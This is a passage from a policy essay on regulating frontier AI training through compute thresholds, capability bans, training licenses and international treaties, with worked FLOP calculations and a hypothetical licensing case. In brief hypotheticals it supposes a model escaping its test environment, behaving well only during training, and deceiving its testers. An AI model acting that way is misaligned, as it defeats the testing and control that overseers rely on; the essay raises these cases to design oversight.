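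Narrower capability bans are easier to apply. Reason reports that in November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. His existing bill uses the term once and does not define it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that current trends point to an intelligence explosion, but he calls a fully closed loop "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than compute thresholds or superintelligence. He distinguishes between handing a task to an AI, automating that task, and automating the whole research process. A ban on the closed loop would still allow Anthropic's supervised 26%.

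A developer could tell beforehand whether it was complying with such a ban, because it decides how to organize its own research. Courts would have to settle how much human involvement is enough to break the loop. Having an engineer approve every change without reading it would presumably not be enough. The ban would also leave open other routes to superintelligence, including training a much larger model under close human supervision.

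### Banning by compute

A developer can work out the size of a training run on paper before it starts. The rule of thumb mentioned earlier is:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the network's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. About two are needed to process the token, because the network multiplies the token's data by each parameter and adds up the results. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more.

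Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B from 2024, would take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would forbid this run because it is more than six times their limit of 10^24, while ControlAI would not require a training license because it is below 10^25. For a model with the same number of parameters, the developer would have to cut the training text to about 2.4 trillion tokens to meet Scher and colleagues' limit, but could use almost 24 trillion before needing ControlAI's license.

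The rule is an approximation, and a statute would need to settle several details. Many current models are divided into parts, only some of which process any given token, and the calculation should count only the parameters in use. The rule also leaves out some of the computation needed to process very long texts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Producing the attempts also takes computation, and the statute would need to specify whether that counts.

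Chips can perform more operations per second on less precise numbers, so a carelessly defined compute limit would reward or punish developers for their choice of number format. Scher and colleagues count both the raw number of operations and the equivalent number in 16-bit format, which is common in AI, and use the higher total. If one 8-bit operation is worth half a 16-bit one, a run of 10^24 8-bit operations still counts as 10^24. A run of 10^24 32-bit operations would count as 2 × 10^24.

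A violation of a compute limit is also the easiest of the three to prove in court. Investigators can estimate the total compute from the model's design and the amount of training data, then check it against a second estimate based on the hardware. They can use invoices, power bills and job logs to establish how many chips a company used and for how long. A thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, need about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the two estimates roughly agree, a defendant will have trouble disputing them unless the total is very close to the limit.

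A compute limit can cover the wrong training runs, because the amount of compute doesn't determine how dangerous a model is. A large run might produce a model that only forecasts the weather, while a small one might use a new method and produce something dangerous. Scher and colleagues' draft makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but this brings capability back into the definition. They also say that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and they chose a low limit because setting it too high could do enormous harm. Their limit would forbid new runs the size of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), two models from 2025 whose weights anyone can download.

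### The thresholds in the main proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals, only four of which gave compute thresholds: the draft by Scher and colleagues, Aguirre's essay, the 2025 edition of "A Narrow Path", and a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button". The table adds Miotti's earlier draft treaty, ControlAI's brief and the two Senate bills. A dash means the proposal has no such threshold or that accounts of it mention none.

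| Proposal | Ban or pause (FLOP) | License, monitoring or testing (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 draft treaty | 10^24 | 10^21 | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 10^22 | Monitoring above about 1.6 × 10^16 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – |
| "A Narrow Path", 2025 edition | 10^27 | 10^25 | License above 10^17, ban above 10^19 |
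| ControlAI's brief | – | 10^25 | License above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | License above 10^18, ban above 10^20 |
| Sanders-Casar bill | 10^25, until safety rules exist | 10^25, once they exist | – |
| S. 2938 | – | 10^26 | – |

The speed limits apply to data centers and make forbidden or unlicensed runs on unmonitored hardware impractical, though some do this better than others. A data center just below ControlAI's licensing threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. A data center just below Aguirre's threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s would need less than four months, which is a practical length for a training run.

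Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen of these widely used chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such a cluster would need two years at full speed to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, so the 16-chip limit protects the ban quite well. But the cluster would need only about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a run requires approval, so the limit does little to prevent unapproved runs above that threshold.

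### Why a fixed number ages

A fixed compute limit becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold annual fall in the computation needed for a given level of capability, somewhat faster than the 2.5-fold fall found for image recognition. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve in just over two years what takes 10^25 FLOP today. The gap between Scher and colleagues' ban and ControlAI's licensing threshold is therefore equivalent to about two years of algorithmic progress.

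To keep covering the same capability, a limit of 10^24 would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 4 × 10^21 after five. The last figure is below the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

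Lower limits are also harder to enforce, because the runs they forbid fit into smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors would become unable to find hidden facilities before other parts of an enforcement system failed. They add that better chips, and methods for training across distant sites with slow connections, make even an unchanged limit harder to enforce.

Developers also use computation on a model after its initial training, and a law can count the part that goes into further training. Scher and colleagues limit further training to 10^23 operations, which is lower than their limit for initial training, and they treat any training of a model that existed before the treaty as further training. The lower limit makes sense because the developer starts with a model that is already capable.

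The rest goes into running the model. Since OpenAI released its o-series models, developers have improved results by letting a model reason at length before it answers. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10^16 operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning for one answer, and none of them count toward a limit on training. Two models with the same training total can therefore have quite different abilities, depending on how much computation their users can afford. Scher and colleagues admit that this shift could weaken their agreement if governments wait too long.

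In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less computation than the teacher needed. If a law counts only the computation in the student's own training run, it may treat a model derived from a very large run as a small one. A strict rule against AIs improving AIs would cover distillation, which is one practical reason to combine capability bans with a compute limit.

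### Rules for keeping the limit current

An aggregation rule adds together all the computation that contributed to a model, whoever carried it out and however many stages it took. Without such a rule, a developer could get around a limit on each run by splitting the training across several runs. California's SB 53, which sets reporting and transparency duties, already counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training. When one model is distilled from another, a law could add some of the teacher model's computation to the student's, or regulate the student because of where it came from. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 took the second approach, treating a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

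Aggregation rules can be too broad. If a model's compute total included all the compute used to train every model whose outputs it learned from, a student project that used a few thousand answers from a commercial chatbot would be over the limit. Exempting models below a minimum cost, as New York does, is a crude solution, but a company can use its own accounts to check whether it is exempt.

The thresholds would be revised periodically to account for better algorithms, and the proposals differ mostly in who decides. ControlAI would leave the thresholds to a board of experts at the national regulator. Under S. 2938, Congress Docket reports, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, subject to approval by Congress. Scher and colleagues' treaty body could propose changes, but the United States and China could each veto them. In an emergency, the body's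 director could lower a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep it.

The number should fall by two-thirds every year, and Congress is unlikely to vote on it that often, so a board seems the better choice. American law allows officials to change what counts as a crime within limits that Congress sets. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which the attorney general could temporarily add a drug to the list of controlled substances, which made producing it a crime. A treaty body's director is not an American official, so the United States would still need a domestic step to give an emergency change legal force against a company.

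Revisions also need a rule for training runs in progress. A large run takes weeks or months, so a developer might start one lawfully and be over a new limit halfway through. The US Constitution forbids punishing people for something that was legal when they did it, but a law could require the developer to stop training the next time it saves a copy of the model. The law would also have to specify what happens to that copy.

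A legislature could avoid repeated decisions by writing reductions into the law, for example by dividing the limit by three every year. Developers could then plan ahead, and nobody could veto a reduction. But the factor of three is an estimate of average past progress. If a treaty also restricted research into better algorithms, as Scher and colleagues want, progress might slow while the limit kept falling. Starting from 10^24, the limit would fall below the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, within two years. An automatic reduction that a board could suspend, after publishing its reasons, would probably be better than either a fixed limit or an automatic reduction that nobody could suspend.

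Mixed tests use compute to select training runs for scrutiny and another criterion to decide how to treat them. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in this way, as a presumption that a developer can contest. ControlAI refers to "general intelligence benchmarks" alongside compute thresholds, and its capability bans also apply to models below those thresholds.

A national ban could sensibly make exceeding a compute limit the main criminal offense, because a developer can calculate the total in advance and a prosecutor can prove it. Developers training models between that limit and a much lower one would have to test them during training and stop if specified abilities appeared. A model trained with less compute than the lower limit could still turn out to be dangerous. A regulator with the right powers could order its developer to stop using it and delete the weights, but it would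 be hard to justify sending anyone to prison for a result that the law had not required them to test for.

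## What a training license requires

A training license is permission from a public authority without which a covered training run is unlawful. If the authority never answers an application, the developer cannot start the run. Notification and registration requirements both let the developer go ahead without an answer. Under a notification duty, the developer informs the authority and sometimes has to wait for a fixed period before training. Registration puts the developer on a list, and the registrar can usually reject only a false or incomplete form. Certification by an auditor amounts to a license only if the law forbids training without the certificate.

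An emergency power also leaves the activity lawful until the authority acts. Anthropic needed no permission to offer Mythos and Fable until the export-control order of June 2026. That order suspended access for all foreign nationals, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

A rule can make an evaluation mandatory and still let a developer proceed without it. OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 would require a government evaluation before the release of the most capable models, but if the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that this rule would be weakest when the evaluator was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

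A notification requirement can develop into licensing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a path on which companies first announce large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval. Chips like those in Aguirre's essay could enforce the wait for approval. In the version *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes, the license expires, so the authority could revoke it by not renewing it.

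### The burden of proof in medicines

American drug law shows why it matters who has to prove what. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed design for licensing frontier AI, recounts how the company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide in 1937. The company had tested its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but no law required a toxicity test. The solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. Officials could seize the drug only because it was labeled an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

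In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But a company could start selling if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. When the maker of the sedative thalidomide applied in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey found the evidence weak. She held the drug back by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, gave the agency 180 days to decide, and made companies prove that their drugs worked.

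At first, Kelsey had suspicions but no proof of harm. She didn't need proof, because the company had to show that thalidomide was safe. If the FDA had been required to prove harm instead, the drug would probably have gone on sale in the United States.

When the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for AI, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would have put the burden on the government, which could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports safety advocates' objection that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

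Medicines law is stricter about sales than about trials, however. A company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after filing unless the FDA stops it, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it. Anyone who thinks that AI is dangerous mainly after release could copy this approach and require only notification of training. The argument for a stricter rule, made earlier for development licenses, is that a model can do harm before its release.

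### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI would license training runs above 10^25 FLOP, data centers and cloud providers above 10^17 FLOP/s, and applications built on licensed models.

For the training license, the developer submits the risk plan and shutdown procedures mentioned earlier. The compute license obliges data centers and cloud providers to track their hardware and verify who their customers are. Its threshold is low. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, 10^17 FLOP/s is only about 100 chips, which cost roughly $3 million in 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would need about eight years to reach the training threshold:

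10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 8 years

To finish the same run in 90 days, a developer would need about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 32 clusters of that size. The wide margin makes it difficult to split a large run across unlicensed sites. It also means that many universities and medium-sized companies would need a compute license even though they will never train a frontier model.

The two licenses work best together if a data center operator has to check the customer's training license before accepting a very large job. In an example from Smith (2024), *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, and OpenAI would apply for permission to train a particular model in one of them. A customer could still split a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part, so the authority would have to add up their reports.

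The application license requires a developer to declare what a product is for and the sector it will be used in. ControlAI wants to prevent companies from building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for one narrow use. Since thousands of products may rely on the same model, approval would be automatic if an application is substantially similar to a licensed one and has no significant capability upgrades. For most products this would work like registration, particularly if applicants judged for themselves what counts as similar.

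A legislature could combine the stages differently. Smith describes a single license granted before development begins, with duties that continue through training and release. He also considers requiring a license only for release, with conditions on how the company trained the model. A release-only license would be simpler, but the authority could not refuse it because of unsafe training until the weights already existed.

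### One application from filing to appeal

Suppose a company called Larkfield wants to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens. This takes 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP by the rule of thumb in the previous section. Larkfield expects to finish in about ten weeks using 100,000 chips at 40% of peak speed. The procedure below mostly follows Salvador, who adapted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for certifying new types of aircraft.

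Larkfield files the model's design, its training data, a timetable, the computation planned for each stage, and the data centers it will use. The authority needs to know who will control the model and whether the run is as large as Larkfield states. The evidence on size is good, as the previous section explained, but the form has to define which computation counts toward the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate training data, or the computation lost when a run fails and engineers restart from an earlier copy of the model. Without clear answers, two honest companies could file different totals for identical runs.

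The risk plan is harder. Larkfield has to forecast how the model will score on set tests at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model), with a margin of error for each forecast. Salvador's scheme gives the company some reason to be accurate, since overestimating the model's abilities means paying for unnecessary security, and underestimating them may lead the authority to pause the run. The authority has to judge whether the forecasts are plausible from Larkfield's record with smaller models and general trends relating performance to computation. This evidence is weakest for the sudden new abilities that matter most.

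Because Larkfield has no model to test yet, it can only make a safety case for the training itself, by showing who can reach the weights, how engineers will test the model and how quickly they can shut it down. Belfield compares such a document to the safety cases required for building and operating nuclear plants. Inspectors can check the security claims, for instance by trying to break in. A strict security standard could exclude every applicant, though. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, the level that should stop criminal gangs and insiders.

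If the authority is satisfied, it licenses only this run. The license names the maximum computation, the data centers, the security measures and the tests. Its conditions should be ones an inspector can check, such as a fixed schedule of tests, which leaves a record, rather than an instruction to "train responsibly." Avin's *AI Regulation*, a flow chart for national rules, has developers start with a minimal version of the model, submit it to an outside evaluator, and then scale up in steps, stopping if risky behavior appears unexpectedly. The authority also needs access to check compliance. The Sanders-Casar bill would give officials complete access to AI companies' digital and physical infrastructure, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026).

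Three weeks into training, Larkfield's model scores far higher than forecast at finding software flaws. The company must revise its later forecasts, and the authority can demand stronger security. In an extreme case, such as a model that matches the world's best a third of the way through training, the authority can pause the run. Officials now have evidence about a real model, which is much better than a forecast. A low score would still prove little, partly because the model might behave well only during training.

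In the fifth week, Larkfield asks to increase the total computation by 20%. The increase raises a new question about risk, so it needs a license amendment, but replacing some broken chips should not need one. Similarly, American nuclear rules let a plant operator make certain changes without prior approval if, among other conditions, it analyzes the change and finds no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents. Larkfield would support its request with a new forecast, which would be better than the original because half the run is complete.

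Then the model escapes from its test environment. The authority suspends the license the same day. It should need only serious grounds for suspicion to do this, and server logs can provide them. Pausing the training is technically easy, since engineers can save a copy of the model and resume later, but it is expensive. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, although Larkfield could use them for other work.

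Revocation should require stronger evidence, such as proof that Larkfield had concealed earlier escapes. The law must also specify what happens to the half-trained weights. ControlAI would let the regulator revoke a developer's licenses and delete its AI systems if the developer broke one of the prohibitions. Deletion is irreversible if it works, so sealing the weights until any appeal is over would be sensible. If Larkfield has already published them, revocation will achieve little, because the regulator can't locate every copy the way the FAA could locate Boeing's 737-9 MAX planes when it grounded them in 2024.

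Finally, Larkfield appeals. A judge can check whether the authority followed its own rules and had evidence for its findings, but is poorly placed to decide whether the model is dangerous. In the United States, Larkfield might also argue that the license restricts speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. If courts disagreed, they could require clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review. They could also make the government justify a refusal, which would shift the burden of proof from the developer to the government. Mark and Scher expect a license with narrow safety tests to survive, because courts do not require these safeguards for rules that regulate the time, place and manner of speech but not its content.

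A training law could set a deadline for licensing decisions without granting a license automatically when the regulator misses it. In England, someone who applies to build a house and gets no decision in time can appeal as if the council had refused. Under a similar rule, Larkfield would get a hearing if its decision were late, but it would still need a license before it could train.

### Licensing without an agreed standard

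In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks who would set the criteria under a related proposal and who would decide whether a model is safe enough. Aviation rules set precise criteria, such as that emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing and that a two-engine airplane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from 400 feet after takeoff. Nobody can write comparable rules for a model that might deceive its testers. Khan notes that experts have not agreed on how to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress in improving themselves, and that even tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons remain unsettled.

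Salvador replies that an authority can begin with general principles and replace them with precise rules as it gains experience. Aviation regulators also make new rules for unfamiliar designs, as the FAA did when it added 32 special conditions to certify the Airbus A380. But the FAA added them to a code it had developed over decades of flights and crashes. An AI authority would start with almost nothing, and advocates of licensing do not want to learn from comparable AI accidents.

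The objection is correct about safety as a whole but weaker about parts of it. An authority could already set standards for protecting weights, testing at checkpoints and shutting down a run. Meeting them all would show that a company was careful, which has some value, but the authority could not certify that the finished model would be safe.

If the law demands proof of safety anyway, the authority will have to refuse everyone or accept weak evidence. Refusing everyone would turn the license requirement into a ban. Supporters of a ban may welcome this, but the legislature should vote on a ban openly rather than leave the decision to licensing officials. A license is more useful for runs that the legislature is willing to allow under the right conditions.

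### Incumbents, officials and delay

Licensing can protect established companies from competition. Smith, who favors considering licensing, warns that excessive burdens could keep a few powerful companies dominant. Belfield responds that frontier training is so expensive that only a few companies can attempt it, and that compliance would be a small fraction of the total cost.

This is more convincing for high thresholds than for low ones. If chips run at 40% of peak speed and cost $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold Belfield discusses, costs about $140 million in computation. A run at ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A long application would burden such a company much more than it would burden Google. As chips improve, the price of a run that needs a license will keep falling.

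Large companies could also shape the tests. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improving AI decides what counts as dangerous, and OpenAI's blueprint would have the government develop its methods together with the companies. The authority would have to hire people from the companies it regulates, since few others have the expertise, and some of them would expect to return. ControlAI wants fees to fund the regulator, as they partly fund the FDA, which would make it less dependent on Congress but more dependent on applicants. Khan suggests conflict-of-interest rules, waiting periods before officials can return to industry, published methods, and leaving the final wording to the public body. These measures would help, but they would do little to reduce the companies' advantage in knowledge.

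Delay is a problem even for an honest authority. Mark and Scher think one of the biggest obstacles to licensing is that the procedures for writing regulations are slow compared with AI progress. Khan reports that a House draft implies about $100 million a year for the government's AI evaluators. Khan thinks the scarcest resource would be expert staff, whom companies can pay far more.

There would at least be few applicants, since Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States. Salvador would also save time by having officials and the company agree on the safety tests for release while the model is still training. He assumed in 2024 that developers release a new generation every one or two years, but that is no longer a safe assumption. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra within about ten weeks of each other in 2026, although a new release does not always require a new large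 training run.

If developers can't start training until the licensing office approves their application, an understaffed office will delay them. This is unfair to a careful company waiting for review, but it also gives the industry a strong reason to lobby for more staff. Under OpenAI's rule, by contrast, a developer benefits when the evaluator is too busy. For training runs that might cause irreversible harm, it is better to make the developer wait.

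### Regulating the company or using private bodies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as companies, rather than model by model, if they spent more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computation. They cite OpenAI's o1-mini as an example of what model-based rules can miss. This small 2024 model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's vetoed bill. Company-wide rules could also cover measures that have little to do with any single training run, such as protecting secret algorithms and watching for sabotage by employees.

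This is a good argument against relying on training licenses alone. But rules for a company do not by themselves stop a particular dangerous run, and a newcomer with an efficient method might stay below the spending threshold. The two approaches can also be combined. Aviation authorities certify both airlines and aircraft types, and an AI authority could similarly license a developer once, inspect it continuously, and still require separate approval for each very large run. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models have some role, and their proposal leaves open how strict the duties on companies should be.

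*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorize several private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance, and Ball expects such a system to adapt faster than a single government regulator. Developers could choose the most lenient certifier, so he includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract them.

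Ball's scheme could improve ordinary safety practice, especially while nobody knows which standards work best. But it is a poor substitute for a license on the most dangerous runs, because a developer that dislikes the conditions can decline to join and train anyway. Protection from lawsuits is also a weak incentive when the feared harm is too large for any court to make the company pay for it. The usual reason for delegating assessment to private bodies does not apply when there are only about five developers to assess. Khan suggests that government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

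## How national licenses would feed a treaty

A licensing authority learns a lot about each training run it approves, but other governments have little reason to trust what it tells them, because its own government may want domestic companies to win. A treaty therefore has to turn national records into information that rival governments can check, preferably without revealing the companies' secrets.

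### One training run, from license to sanctions

Suppose Canada has joined the treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and a Canadian company called Pinemoor wants to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or just under ten days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of peak speed. The run is well below the level the treaty bans but above its reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so Canada must report the run before it starts.

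Pinemoor first applies for a Canadian license. The license records who is training the model, in which data center, on which chips, when, and with how much computation. Canada's licensing threshold has to be at or below the treaty's reporting threshold for this to work. If Canada had copied ControlAI's threshold of 10^25, Pinemoor would not have applied and Canada would have nothing to report.

Canada then declares two things to the treaty body. The first is a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, with the location, number, type and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected. Canada has to update it at least every 90 days. The second is a report on Pinemoor's run, including the training code, the training data and the estimated FLOP. Canada probably doesn't have to share Pinemoor's customer list and business plans, although the treaty body may ask for more documents.

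The code and data are the most sensitive part. The treaty body's staff may examine them at the data center under supervision, with a log of who looked at what, and inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. But the draft requires the treaty body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Another article bars parties from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Since the treaty body can ask for copies of the unfinished model, Pinemoor would want to know which of these rules applies to those copies.

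Before training starts, an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Pinemoor therefore needs permission from the American and Chinese governments in addition to its Canadian license.

During the run, inspectors compare the declaration with what they can measure. They can count chips, meter the electricity, and rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match. Much of this resembles nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

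Suppose Pinemoor's chips keep drawing full power for 14 days after the run should have ended, which is enough for another 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If Pinemoor used that compute to train its finished model further, it broke the treaty's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on such training, but if it was only running the model for customers, it did nothing wrong.

Any party to the treaty can file a complaint. Canada then has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. A well-written license helps Canada respond, because it lets the government demand the job logs that Pinemoor agreed to keep. If the explanation is unconvincing, the treaty's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and Canada must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make Canada give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include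 cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. These measures are all aimed at Canada, and Canadian law determines whether anyone at Pinemoor pays a fine or goes to prison.

Pinemoor is an easy case because it applied for a license. If a company trains in secret, its government has no record to declare (a later section covers how governments might find such a company). A licensing authority may also not know about its own military's training runs, so the government would have to declare those separately. Scher and colleagues' draft covers military runs, though it allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites.

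### The duty to legislate in older treaties

Canada can meet its treaty obligations only if its law lets officials make Pinemoor apply for a license, keep records and admit foreign inspectors. Older treaties vary in how explicitly they require parties to pass such laws.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the clearest example of a treaty enforced through national law. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, each party must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states, including by "enacting penal legislation". It must extend these penal laws to its citizens abroad, but this requirement covers only "natural persons", so it does not apply to companies' conduct in other countries. Each party must also name a National Authority as its point of contact and tell the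 treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), what measures it has taken.

Parties still legislate through their own constitutional processes and choose their own penalties. An OPCW paper accepts either criminal or administrative sanctions as penal legislation, so one country could imprison people for something that another punishes with a fine.

India's chemical weapons bill shows how such a law can supply a treaty body with information. The bill would require anyone engaged in relevant activities to register, according to its explanatory statement, as reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon. The National Authority would collect data, check declarations for accuracy and completeness, coordinate OPCW inspections and protect confidential information. *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority (NACWC), describes the resulting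 system, in which the state regulates chemical plants and the OPCW inspects them. An AI licensing authority could do much the same for an AI treaty.

Nuclear safeguards agreements put more emphasis on bookkeeping. The standard agreement, which the IAEA adopted in the early 1970s, obliges a state to maintain a national system of accounting for and controlling nuclear material. It also sets detailed rules for the records, such as a requirement to report changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred. But the agreement has no equivalent of the chemical convention's clause on penal legislation, so a state can choose between statutes, regulations and direct ownership of its nuclear industry.

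Iraq ran an undeclared enrichment program even though its declared material was well accounted for. Inspectors uncovered the program after the 1991 Gulf War, and partly in response, the IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. They must also admit inspectors to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. But the protocol is weaker on private research, requiring governments to make only "every reasonable effort" to provide information about work they do not fund, authorize or control. This exception would be a serious flaw in an AI treaty, since private companies do most frontier research.

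The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, requires each party to license imports and exports of controlled substances. Under *Article 4B*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), each party had to set up its licensing system by January 1, 2000, or within three months of the article taking effect for it, whichever came later. Developing countries could wait until 2002 or 2005 for some substances. Each party must also report on its system to the protocol's secretariat within three months of introducing it, as UNEP's *Decision XX/14* notes. Article 4B leaves each country to decide which office issues the licenses, when to refuse one and how to punish smugglers. The article covers only trade, so it does not require factories to have a license to make the substances.

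An AI treaty would do well to borrow from all three agreements. It could require each party to license training by a fixed date, as Article 4B of the Montreal Protocol does for trade, to punish unlicensed training, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical weapons, and to keep accounts of chips as detailed as those for uranium. The fixed date is probably the most useful part, because other countries can check on that date whether the law exists, and complain if it doesn't, before anyone has trained anything dangerous.

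### What the draft AI treaties require

None of the three main drafts contains a clause as clear as Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Miotti's draft obliges each party to prohibit or regulate AI systems above the draft's thresholds, take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, and impose its own regulations on developers whose work could threaten security. Its first twelve articles do not expressly require parties to pass a statute or set penalties. Parties would report large concentrations of chips to "relevant international authorities", which might not exist yet. They would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes.

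Scher and colleagues' draft treaty shares much of its text with the earlier annotated treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*. Both require each party to "ban and prohibit" training above the limits and not to permit it within its jurisdiction. However, the only express duty to enact statutes, in Article IX, concerns penalties for banned research. A duty to enact statutes for the training ban, which is central to both drafts, is only implied.

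In practice, a government could hardly prohibit training without a law. Under general international law, a state cannot use gaps in its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so Canada would be in breach if a Canadian company carried out a banned run, whether or not the treaty mentioned statutes. But an express duty to legislate would let other parties object earlier. The omission is easy to fix, and a little surprising, since Scher and colleagues cite the American statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent.

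The drafts differ more in who runs the treaty:

| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Yearly conference of parties; an agency still to be negotiated | Council of 15, usually by majority | Executive Council of the United States and China, by consensus |
| Mid-sized runs | National regulation | Report to the treaty body; 30 days' silence counts as approval | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
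| Who learns of a declared run | Not specified | The treaty body only, unless it finds a violation | The treaty body, the United States and China |
| Express duty to pass statutes | None | For penalties on banned research | For penalties on banned research |

The 30-day rule works like the American drug law of 1938. The treaty body can extend the deadline as often as it likes, which makes the rule less risky than it looks, though a party can appeal against excessive delays. Scher and colleagues' version is stricter because a training run cannot start until both inspectors have signed.

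The change in who governs matters more. In the annotated treaty, the five permanent members of the Security Council have reserved seats but no vetoes, and the other parties elect ten more members, so a majority could order an inspection in China over China's objection. Scher and colleagues' draft requires consensus for a challenge inspection, so the United States and China can each block one on their own territory.

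Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries use their own intelligence services for verification. A party with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence could also take protective actions without waiting for the Council, which would review them afterward. This is realistic, since neither country is likely to let others outvote it on a question of national security. But it means that in a dispute between the two countries that matter most, the formal procedure may go no further than consultation, after which each would rely on its own threats.

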